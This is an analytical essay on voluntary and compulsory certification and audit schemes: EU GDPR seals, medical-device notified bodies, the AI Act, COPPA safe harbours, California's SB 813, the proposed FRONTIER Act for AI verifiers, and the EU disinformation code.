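Europrivacy grew out of a research programme that the European Commission and the Swiss government helped fund. The European Centre for Certification and Privacy in Luxembourg owns it. The certificate was already in use by November 2018, when EuropaWire (2018) published a statement from Gary LaFever, chief executive of Anonos, an American privacy technology company. LaFever said the certificate's credibility had been instrumental in getting leading analysts to cover a new Anonos product. The certificate then had no standing under the GDPR, since the EDPB had not approved the criteria and no authority had accredited a certifier.

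The EDPB approved the Europrivacy criteria on 10 October 2022, which made Europrivacy the first European Data Protection Seal. Its owner announced a new era for privacy compliance (Europrivacy, 2022), but no certifier could yet issue the seal. In February 2023 Accredia developed the first accreditation procedure for it, following requirements from Italy's data protection authority. To save other countries from writing their own, Accredia then submitted the procedure to the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, which approved it.

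The consultancy PwC Luxembourg received its certificate on 14 June 2024, twenty months after the EDPB approved the scheme (PwC Luxembourg, *A Europe First*, 2024). It had to use a Hungarian certifier because the authority in Luxembourg, where the scheme is based, did not accredit a certifier for it until October 2025 (CNPD, *Rapport annuel 2025*). The Luxembourg certifier belongs to the accounting firm EY, and in January 2026 EY Luxembourg (2026) still described itself as one of "the very few entities in Europe" able to issue the seal.

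In April 2026 the EDPB adopted two opinions that widened the scheme. One extended the ordinary seal to companies outside the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) that fall under the GDPR because they sell to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. The other approved a separate version for companies that the GDPR does not cover but that receive personal data from Europe. Ravia and Hammer (2026) point out in *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance* that this was the first time the EDPB had approved any certification as a legal basis for such transfers.

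According to PPC Land (2026), a company that wants to receive data this way must first assess whether its own country's laws would stop it from meeting the criteria. If they would, the application ends. The company must also appoint a data protection officer, even where the GDPR would not require one, and sign a contract with the European sender that lets the people concerned enforce the rules against it directly. If it loses the certificate, it must return or delete the data. Transfers can start only after the certifier has issued the certificate, so auditors have to test some safeguards on fake data and check them again at the next yearly audit. Companies that share control of the data with the sender cannot use the scheme, which rules out many arrangements in online advertising.

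Standard contractual clauses remain far easier to use. Ravia and Hammer also note that the European sender must still check that the certificate is valid and covers the transfer. The seal may appeal more to a firm that receives data from hundreds of European customers, all asking for the same assurances, than to a firm with three customers.

The formal procedure for these two opinions took less than three months, from 29 January to 15 April 2026. But the Luxembourg authority had been revising both sets of criteria with the owner throughout 2024 and 2025.

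A Europrivacy certificate becomes valid only when the owner publishes it in an online registry, so the registry should give a nearly complete count. It had 24 certificates in early May 2026, and Europrivacy's November list had 31. Five companies, Iberdrola, Leapmotor, Vinted, Huawei and Piano, account for 12 of the 31. Five of the eight entries added since May belong to the Chinese brands Leapmotor and Huawei. The April opinions may not explain these entries, because both brands have European subsidiaries that could have applied under the old rules, and none of the 31 descriptions mentions a transfer abroad.

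The certificate codes also roughly indicate how many certifiers are active. Aindo, an Italian maker of synthetic data, and Iberdrola, the Spanish energy company, both got their certificates from the Norwegian certifier DNV, and both codes begin with the same four characters. If that prefix identifies the certifier, only five firms have issued the 31 certificates, and two of those firms issued 25 of them.

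### Luxembourg's own scheme and the British ones

Luxembourg's national scheme, GDPR-CARPA, had a simpler path because one authority, the CNPD, wrote the criteria, adopted them and accredited the certifiers. It held its first public consultation in June 2018, before any other authority had a scheme, and a second in May 2021. It adopted the criteria in May 2022 after the EDPB's review, according to the CNPD's *The certification scheme "GDPR CARPA"*. Five months later it accredited an EY company, the first GDPR certifier in the EU. The accounting firm Grant Thornton followed in May 2023. Having one authority handle every step shortened the wait for certifiers, but the criteria still took about four years from first consultation to adoption.

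The scheme is strict and narrow. Only organisations in Luxembourg can apply, and it excludes services aimed at children under 16. The certifier must produce an accountant's assurance report, which covers how a company's controls worked over a period as well as how they were designed. That period must be at least six months, according to Grant Thornton Luxembourg's *About GDPR-CARPA*, so a company that has only just improved its practices cannot get a certificate yet. The auditors repeat the audit every year. The certificate does not certify that the data is secure, and the CNPD advises companies to look at other certificates for that.

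Britain kept Articles 42 and 43 after leaving the EU but no longer needed the EDPB's opinion. Its data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), approves criteria, and the national accreditation body, UKAS, accredits certifiers. In 2021, before the EDPB had approved any seal, the ICO approved three schemes, covering companies that dispose of old computers, products that check people's ages, and online services that children use. Hunton's *UK ICO Approves the First UK GDPR Certification Scheme Criteria* reports that UKAS accredited certifiers for them soon afterwards. In March 2023 the ICO approved a fourth scheme, for training and qualification services.

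The UK moved quickly but did not produce many more schemes. In *UK GDPR certification under Art. 42*, the privacy consultant Ralph O'Brien calls progress slow so far. The ICO has been reviewing its approved schemes since a new data law passed in June 2025, and the review gives companies considering a certificate another reason to wait.

Certificates are hard to count in both countries. In the certification chapter of its 2025 annual report, the CNPD lists the certifiers it accredited but gives no number of certificates. The ICO lists schemes in its register and leaves each certifier to publish its own list of clients.

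| Scheme | Criteria approved | First certifier accredited | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europrivacy | October 2022, by the EDPB | By June 2024 | 31 in November 2026 |
| GDPR-CARPA | May 2022, by the CNPD | October 2022 | No total in the CNPD's 2025 report |
| First three UK schemes | 2021, by the ICO | 2021 | Each certifier publishes its own list |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Not a GDPR scheme | Not applicable | 96,709 in 2024 |

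### What buyers pay for

ISO/IEC 27001, in the last row of the table, is an international standard for managing information security. TechGDPR's *GDPR certification* warns that a certificate for it does not count as certification under Article 42, but companies still buy it. ISO (2017) counted 33,290 valid certificates worldwide in 2016, and GlobalSTD (2025) gives 96,709 for 2024, covering 179,877 sites. The growth is only approximate because ISO changed its counting method for 2024, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026). There are about 3,100 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for every Europrivacy certificate, though the comparison is lopsided because ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2005 and sells throughout the world.

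ISO does not require certification or carry it out. ISO (2009) explained that companies choose it because they believe independent confirmation adds value. In practice, the value comes largely from other companies, which often ask their suppliers for this certificate by name. A supplier can certify a whole business unit and give every customer the same answer.

A GDPR certificate is harder to use this way. Few purchasing departments have heard of it, and each certificate covers one operation. Iberdrola has three entries in the Europrivacy registry, all with the same description of how it signs up customers online. The carmaker Leapmotor has separate entries for marketing, connected services and maintenance. Certification also takes considerable work. Europrivacy has 213 criteria and 659 requirements, according to *Europrivacy Certification* (2026), a brochure from ECIJA, a law firm that prepares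 companies for the audit.

The European Commission's 2019 study *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* identified four influences on whether companies adopt a certificate: economics, quality, endorsement by authorities, and reputation. A GDPR seal's one advantage over ISO/IEC 27001 is official endorsement. So far, that endorsement seems to have rather little effect on adoption without the other three.

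About half of the certificates in the registry concern dealings with consumers, such as electricity contracts, car services and insurance. The history of codes would suggest more business-to-business use, since all three EU-wide codes serve firms that process data for other businesses. ECIJA also sees particular interest in using the seal between such firms and their customers. Some of the companies certified for consumer dealings may hope to impress the public, while others may have the authorities in mind. In July 2024 Lithuania's data protection authority fined Vinted, a second-hand clothes marketplace, about €2.4 million, partly for mishandling requests to delete data and for blocking users without telling them. Vinted's two certificates cover its handling of users' data requests and its moderation, including account restrictions. For a company in that position, an outside audit of the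 operations that went wrong could be worth the price even if no customer notices the seal.

Europrivacy had no official certificates in 2023 because it lacked certifiers. The shortage explains less of the small number of certificates in 2026, when several certifiers could issue the seal to a company in any EU country. ISO/IEC 27001 has plenty of certifiers because many companies want certification, and a firm deciding whether to seek accreditation for a GDPR scheme will first consider how many clients it is likely to get. Weak demand and scarce certifiers therefore reinforce each other.

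Outsiders also can't easily see what happens to a company that breaks the rules. One entry in the May registry, for a recruiting module, was gone by November. The registry doesn't include a reason, so the company may have lost the certificate, let it go, or had it reissued under another name.

### Medical devices: when the certificate is compulsory

EU law on medical devices shows the effect of the same shortage when companies must be certified. A maker of pacemakers or hip implants cannot sell them in the EU without a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private companies, that a national authority has designated to assess products. Makers of the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages, can declare compliance themselves.

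A 2017 regulation tightened the rules after a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. It required more clinical evidence and put more products, including much medical software, under the oversight of notified bodies. It also made every notified body apply again for designation under stricter conditions. More than 50 bodies had worked under the older rules. The first designation under the new rules came only in January 2019, and about 20 bodies had been designated when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic.

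Certificates under the old rules remained usable for a time, but the last were to expire in May 2024. In January 2023 the Commission proposed extending that deadline, reporting that the 36 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules by October 2022 and issued 1,990 certificates. About 21,400 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued around 7,000 new ones by then.

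The total rose from 1,990 to 7,000 certificates in 19 months, or about 264 a month. At that pace, replacing the other 14,400 would take another 55 months, until the end of 2028. This is a rough estimate because it assumes each old certificate needs one new one, but manufacturers drop some products and add others.

Legislators accepted most of that delay. In March 2023 they gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that the manufacturer had applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by September 2024. The conditions were sensible because manufacturers could otherwise have put off applying until the end of the extension. Without any extension, thousands of certificates would have lapsed, and the Commission feared that hospitals would run short of devices. But the extension also meant that patients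 went on using products that nobody had checked against the new standards.

Compulsory certification guaranteed certifiers a market, and the number of notified bodies rose from about 20 in 2021 to around 50 in 2025. Far fewer firms have become certifiers for Europrivacy, which is voluntary. A shortage of certifiers can therefore leave a voluntary scheme almost unused for years, while in a compulsory scheme it is more likely to lead to a postponed deadline.

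### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Others are safety components of products that already need outside checks, such as machinery or medical devices. The duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. The 2026 omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month.

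This resembles what happened with medical devices, but certifiers played a smaller part. Most providers of systems that are high-risk because of their use can assess themselves without a notified body, so a shortage of certifiers could not have delayed most of these systems. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where a provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied official technical standards.

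Europe's standards organisations missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, which serve the same purpose as approved criteria in GDPR certification. When it proposed the delay in November 2025, the Commission blamed the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It wanted the rules to start once it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law made those the fixed start dates. Companies can plan for a firm date, but the rules will start whether or not the standards are finished, unless legislators postpone them again.

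Certifiers matter more for products. The notified body that assesses a medical device would also have to check the AI inside it. Because August 2028 falls between the two deadlines for replacing old medical device certificates, manufacturers could be asking the same bodies for AI checks and new certificates at the same time. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, which would end the overlap for the industry with the longest queue. Makers of other products with AI inside would still need notified bodies that understand it, and a body cannot prove that it does until there are standards to test against.

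## Children's privacy in the United States: approved private programmes, and proposals to copy them for AI

Europe's data protection codes and seals give companies little legal protection. The United States has since 2000 offered much more to companies that run websites and apps for children. If a company follows the guidelines of an approved private programme, the law treats it as complying with the government's rule. Legislators have since proposed similar arrangements for AI developers.

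### How the safe harbour works

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers online services aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know a user is under 13. Operators must tell parents what personal information they collect and get a parent's consent before collecting it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the law through its COPPA Rule. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

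The Act also creates a safe harbour, which treats members of an approved programme as complying with the law. Any industry group or company can submit guidelines for a programme. According to the FTC's *Safe Harbor Program*, the agency must invite public comment and decide within 180 days. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the Rule does. A programme must also review every member's information practices at least once a year, discipline members that break the guidelines, and resolve consumers' complaints, according to Mintz's *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014).

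In return, the FTC tells companies that they will usually face the programme's own review and discipline instead of a formal investigation. The FTC can still act against a member, but the Rule requires it to consider the member's record in the programme and whether the member fixed the problem.

This protection can save a company a lot of money. In 2016 New York's attorney general, who can also enforce COPPA, found illegal tracking technology on four companies' children's websites. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid $835,000 between them. Hasbro paid no penalty because it belonged to a safe harbour programme.

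### The approved programmes

The FTC approved its first three programmes in 2001, about a year after the Rule took effect. They were run by the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU, an advertising industry body), the Entertainment Software Rating Board (which rates video games) and TRUSTe (a privacy certification company). PRIVO's *COPPA Safe Harbor Program* dates from 2004. Aristotle joined in 2012, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves New COPPA Safe Harbor Program* describes it as the fifth. The FTC added kidSAFE and iKeepSafe in 2014.

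Approval was much faster than under the GDPR, which sets no time limit for national authorities, but it was not automatic. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014) reports that commenters doubted whether kidSAFE could enforce its guidelines and kidSAFE changed its programme in response.

The FTC's public list includes the programmes but not their members, so it doesn't show how many companies they cover. Without that number, nobody can calculate what share of children's services the safe harbour covers.

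### TRUSTe and Aristotle

TRUSTe promised that it recertified every company carrying its seal each year. In a 2014 case, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this step more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed to report more to the FTC about its children's programme and keep records on it for ten years.

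The case covered all of TRUSTe's seals, so it doesn't show how many children's sites missed a review. New York's attorney general later examined the children's programme itself and found that TRUSTe's scans for tracking technology had left out most or all of the children's pages on some clients' sites. TRUSTe paid $100,000 in a 2017 settlement.

The FTC did not withdraw its approval after either case. It approved a revised version of TRUSTe's programme in July 2017 by a vote of 2–0, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The revision required members to check each year what information outside companies were collecting from children on their sites.

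Aristotle is the only programme to have lost its approval. After FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members well enough, Aristotle decided to withdraw. In August 2021 the FTC removed it from its list of approved programmes and told its members they could no longer claim the safe harbour through it. They could apply to another programme or answer directly to the FTC.

Expelling a member can also have little effect. CARU ended the membership of the games company Miniclip in 2015, but Miniclip kept claiming to be a member until 2019. The FTC settled with Miniclip in 2020 without a fine.

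### Who wants a seal

If a seal is easy to get, the companies with the most to gain from it may be those that customers would otherwise distrust. Economists call this adverse selection. Benjamin Edelman, then an economist at Harvard, tested for it in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006. He checked which of about half a million of the most visited websites held a TRUSTe seal. He then compared sites with and without the seal using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites for spam, spyware and similar problems.

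SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate for other sites. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for differences such as a site's popularity. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, a network of business associations with stricter admission rules, did slightly better than average.

Edelman's study is limited here because it covered TRUSTe's general privacy seal rather than the children's programme, and because SiteAdvisor's tests measured more than the seal promised. A site could follow its published privacy policy and still send spam. The comparison with the Better Business Bureau still suggests that the problem came from lenient admission, not from certification itself.

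In a later study, *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 popular free children's Android apps and recorded what data they sent out. Most of the apps were potentially violating COPPA. Apps certified by safe harbour programmes did not clearly do better, and some of the data suggested they did worse. The researchers concluded that self-regulation appeared to be ineffective here.

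### The company pays its checker

A member pays its programme a fee and can leave for a competing programme. A strict programme may therefore lose members, often the ones that most need checking. A lenient programme mainly risks losing the FTC's approval.

A simple model shows how large that risk has to be. Suppose strict checking costs a programme a share *s* of its yearly income, because some members leave. Lenient checking keeps them, but brings a yearly chance *q* of losing approval, which would cost the programme *T* years of income. Leniency pays when

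*s* > *q* × *T*

By August 2021 the seven programmes had operated for a combined total of about 100 years and one had lost its approval, a rate of about 1% a year. If losing approval costs a programme ten years of income, then at that rate leniency is profitable when strict checking would reduce income by more than 10%. A lenient programme probably runs a higher risk than average, and at 3% a year the threshold rises to 30%. This calculation leaves out reputation, which probably matters more to the video game industry's rating board than to a company whose main business is selling certificates.

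### The 2025 rule changes

The FTC finished revising the COPPA Rule in January 2025. Before the revision, programmes sent the FTC a yearly report that combined the results for all their members, so the agency could not easily see which companies a programme had checked or how it had treated them.

Each programme must now publish a list of its members and the services it has certified, and update the list every six months. Its yearly report to the FTC must name every member and any that have left, describe disciplinary actions, and include consumers' complaints about violations of the guidelines. The programme must also explain its business model, including whether it sells members other services such as training. From 2028 it must report every three years on the technology it uses to assess members.

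These changes make leniency easier to detect, which raises *q* in the model. The FTC could use the names of departing members to see when a company leaves a strict programme for a lenient one. Public lists let outsiders make comparisons like Edelman's and more easily expose companies that falsely claim membership, as Miniclip did. But members still choose their programme and pay it, and the reports help only if FTC staff have time to read them.

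### California's SB 813

In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, proposed a much larger legal reward for AI developers. Under his bill, SB 813, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. In the March 2025 version, a certificate would have given civil immunity for harms the AI caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

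The protection shrank with each rewrite, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. An early version made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer sued over an injury could defeat the claim by showing that it was certified at the time. A later one created a rebuttable presumption, so the court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The bill stalled in 2025. Its main backer, the non-profit Fathom, planned to return in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

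The bill became law on 9 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant to the case but does not settle it.

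This is a weak reward, because courts would often consider such an audit anyway when judging whether a company had been careful. The final law therefore leaves developers in much the same position as companies considering a GDPR seal, who must pay for only a modest legal benefit. The law does create official criteria for auditors, which other laws could later use.

### Compulsory verification

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would instead require the largest developers to hire a verifier. The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would need a federal licence from the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department.

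The verifier would assess whether a developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risks acceptable, which the bill defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing those risks. A catastrophic risk is one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, in ways such as helping to make a weapon or escaping human control. The process would work as follows:

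1. The verifier gets access to unredacted documents, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, it sends the same report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether its plans are adequate.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

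A developer that breaks these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. Smaller but still large developers would need only a yearly outside audit to check whether they follow their own published safety framework.

OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026), which was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). By the middle of that month, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

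States have acted too. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as enacted an Illinois law requiring yearly outside audits of large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing verifiers, and Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers of the most advanced models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one of the Act's targets.

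### Which COPPA safeguards the AI laws include

| Safeguard | COPPA safe harbour | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval of the checker | FTC, after public comment | State agency | Commerce Department licence |
| Regular checks of each company | At least yearly | None required | At least every six months |
| Discipline by the checker | Required | None | Referral to the government |
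| Complaints from the public | The programme must handle them | No provision | The public can report safety incidents to the government |
| Results for named companies go to the government | Yes, in more detail since the 2025 changes | No; verifiers report on their own methods and funding | Yes, in every assessment |
| Public information about companies checked | List of members | None required | Summary and redacted report |
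| Company can pay its own checker | Yes | Yes, but not according to the result | Yes, with conflict-of-interest rules to follow |
| Legal reward | Deemed compliance | The audit is relevant evidence | None; verification is compulsory |

SB 813 omits most of what the FTC requires of a children's privacy programme. The omissions matter less than they would have in 2025, because the final law no longer gives developers legal protection. If it had kept that protection without requiring yearly checks and discipline, it would have repeated COPPA's weaknesses without its safeguards.

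The FRONTIER Act is stricter than COPPA in most respects, but developers would still choose their verifiers and could replace them. The bill bans results-based payment for the yearly audits of large developers. For the verifiers of the very largest developers, it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations.

Competition among verifiers could also cause more trouble in AI than in children's privacy, because probably fewer than ten companies would meet the thresholds. A verifier with two clients of similar size would lose half its income if one left. In the model above, with *T* at ten years, leniency would be profitable for that verifier unless it faced more than a 5% chance each year of losing its licence. That is five times the average yearly rate at which COPPA programmes had lost approval by August 2021.

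### The arguments over verifiers

Fathom argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write testing methods into law. It wants the government to set the goal, license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods, then withdraw the licence of any whose work fails in practice. Fathom says it takes no money from AI developers or other corporations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act.

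The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified fail to keep risks acceptable, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could operate for years before a failure exposed it. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, and the value of this power would depend largely on how often the Under Secretary used it.

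The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. The immunity should attract firms to the work, since fear of liability puts off monitors of GDPR codes, but it also removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful.

Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. As introduced, the bill would fine a developer for failing to respond to a verifier's recommendations. It contains no clear penalty for responding without making the changes, although later regulations might add one.

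Industry groups objected to SB 813 for other reasons. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June version, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce as doubting that a proposed seven-member commission could set standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law dropped the commission. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that states would produce conflicting standards. In a joint letter on a related bill, several industry associations argued that an AI auditing profession barely existed, with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The associations had an interest in delay, but the committee agreed that the lack of rules for auditors was probably the main obstacle to requiring audits.

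Auditors also disagree about what to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A children's programme can check whether a site asks for a parent's consent, but a verifier of advanced AI has to judge whether safeguards would hold up against uses that nobody has tried yet.

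Even an independent tester may need the developer's money to do its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of AI processing to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paid for the processing, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). California's ban on payment by results would not prevent this kind of dependence.

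The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic, an AI developer, suggested in June 2026 that the government could pay evaluators or arrange a shared fund. If developers paid into the fund and an official body assigned the verifiers, a company could no longer punish a strict verifier by dropping it. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act includes such a fund.

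## The EU disinformation code: from voluntary pledge to audited commitment

The largest online platforms in Europe already undergo the kind of outside checks that American legislators want for AI developers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. For companies that signed the code of conduct on disinformation, the audits have also had to cover that code since July 2025. The code began in 2018 as a pledge with no legal force, and the companies cut back their commitments just before it gained legal force.

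### The 2018 and 2022 codes

Online platforms and advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. No authority could fine a company for ignoring it, and the companies reported on themselves. The European Commission had initiated the code, and critics whom Vander Maelen quotes called it a "government-initiated" form of self-regulation.

When the Commission assessed the first code in 2020, it found that platforms applied it unevenly across services and countries and had no shared definitions. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) reports that other reviewers had similar complaints. They said that the commitments were vague and had no measurable objectives, and that nobody independent verified the companies' claims.

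The strengthened code of 2022 was meant to fix this by being more detailed. It contains 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, most of which require signatories to answer questions or supply figures. The four measures in Commitment 27, for example, are to help set up an independent body that vets researchers seeking access to platforms' data, help fund it, share personal data with the researchers it approves, and run pilot projects in the meantime. Signatories have to describe what they did on each measure and report how many research projects received data. The largest platforms report every six months.

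About 40 organisations have signed, but this number is a poor guide to uptake because many of them are fact-checkers, campaign groups and research organisations. One of the latest is QuotaClimat, a French climate-information group, which joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). Most of the disinformation the code covers circulates on services owned by a handful of companies. Each of these companies fills in a form listing the measures it accepts for each service and can leave out the rest.

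### What the platforms' reports were worth

In early 2023, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published the first reports under the 2022 code, 859 pages in all. In Mündges and Park's study of these reports, two researchers independently scored the response to each measure as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good) and noted whether written information or data was missing. The lead authors settled disagreements.

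The average score was 1.9. Google scored 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0, the lowest possible score. Even without Twitter, 49% of the measures lacked some of the written information and 58% lacked some of the data. Some answers were irrelevant, such as Instagram's contribution on media literacy, a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Others were hard to believe, such as TikTok's figure for fake accounts, 0.0067% of its monthly users, when Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%.

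These scores measure the quality of a company's reporting, so a company could score 3 by describing weak measures fully and honestly. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, tried to assess what companies actually did. Botan and Meyer led its evaluation of four companies on eight commitments in the first half of 2024, reported in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). Two reviewers graded each service's report and checked its claims against outside sources where they could. The team also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about how well the measures worked.

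Of the 32 grades for compliance, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. All eight of Microsoft's were low, although Botan and Meyer note that its services carry a different level of risk. The experts' opinions often didn't match the grades. TikTok had the best grades of the four companies, but the fact-checkers rated its support for them very poor. Meta's grades on the research commitments were partial or low, yet the researchers in the survey rated its support excellent. So an outsider can't learn much from a complete report about whether a measure works.

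The survey has little data on some platforms. In *Accountability in name only*, a later article on the fact-checking commitments, Botan (2026) counted 50 agreements between the fact-checkers who responded and the platforms' services. Of these, 36 were with Facebook and Instagram, four with TikTok and two with YouTube. The grades also depend on judgement. Google's cooperation with fact-checkers was rated high in the EDMO evaluation but only partial in Botan's article. The evidence seems more solid for the fact-checkers' main complaint, which is that they rarely learn whether their work led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people. Botan calls the platforms' cooperation symbolic compliance. The fact-checkers' own association, EFCSN (2024), had gone further and accused some companies of misrepresenting their current policies in their reports. Its members have a stake in this, since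 the code commits platforms to financially sustainable cooperation with them.

None of this shows whether Europeans see less disinformation than they would without the code. The signatories had promised indicators to measure this within nine months of signing, but Mündges and Park found that the working group responsible had not produced a workable proposal in time. A pilot study by the company TrustLab measured how often searches for disinformation keywords returned disinformation. It covered only three countries, and most people see posts in a feed that the platform selects, not through searches.

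Platforms mostly report counts of their own actions. Meta reported removing more than 4.4 million ads from Facebook and Instagram in EU countries in the first half of 2024, over 170,000 of them for breaking its misinformation policy, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Without an estimate of how many violating ads ran, readers can't tell whether Meta removed most of them or very few.

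### What the DSA added

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose, including to elections and public debate, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Neither article contains much detail, but Article 45 requires the Commission to encourage voluntary codes that could provide it.

In October 2024 the signatories asked for the disinformation code to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA). IRIS Merlin's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, endorsed it on 13 February 2025. This took four months, whereas GDPR codes have taken years. It helped that the text had existed since 2022. The DSA also does not require the accredited monitoring body that a private-sector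 GDPR code needs, because the auditors who already examine each platform also check its compliance with the code.

A signatory gains a little legal certainty. Full adherence "may be considered as an appropriate risk mitigation measure", according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). When the Commission added a separate code on illegal hate speech to the DSA framework a few weeks earlier, it specified that joining a code does not create a presumption of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*. In exchange, the signatory's auditor checks every year whether the company has kept its commitments. After a negative finding, the company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

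A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, and its auditor still checks whether it does. Under Recital 104, the Commission could consider an unexplained refusal of its invitation to join when deciding whether a company has broken the law. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based non-profit that signed the code in 2023, interprets this strictly in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, arguing that a company outside the code must show that its own measures work at least as well. The recital's wording is softer, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties.

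Breaking the code is penalised indirectly. If signatories systematically fail to comply, Article 45 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the Commission and the Board invite them to take action. Fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover are for breaches of the DSA itself. A broken commitment matters mainly as evidence that a company has not done enough to reduce a risk.

### Signing less

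Vander Maelen, writing before the DSA applied, noted that its mixture of voluntary codes and official pressure left it unclear how far a platform could abandon commitments it had already made. In January 2025 the platforms abandoned quite a lot of them. On 22 January, three weeks before the endorsement, the Commission published the new forms from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 forms for 11 services and found that the average service had gone from 77 measures to 53, a cut of 31%. (It counted 132 possible measures, because it included four commitments that have none.)

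The cut looks deeper without the sections on running the code, such as its website, task force and reporting rules. Those sections account for 28 of the 53 remaining measures. The measures that deal directly with disinformation fell 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8 per service.

The table sets each company's cuts beside its earlier scores from Mündges and Park and its grades from EDMO.

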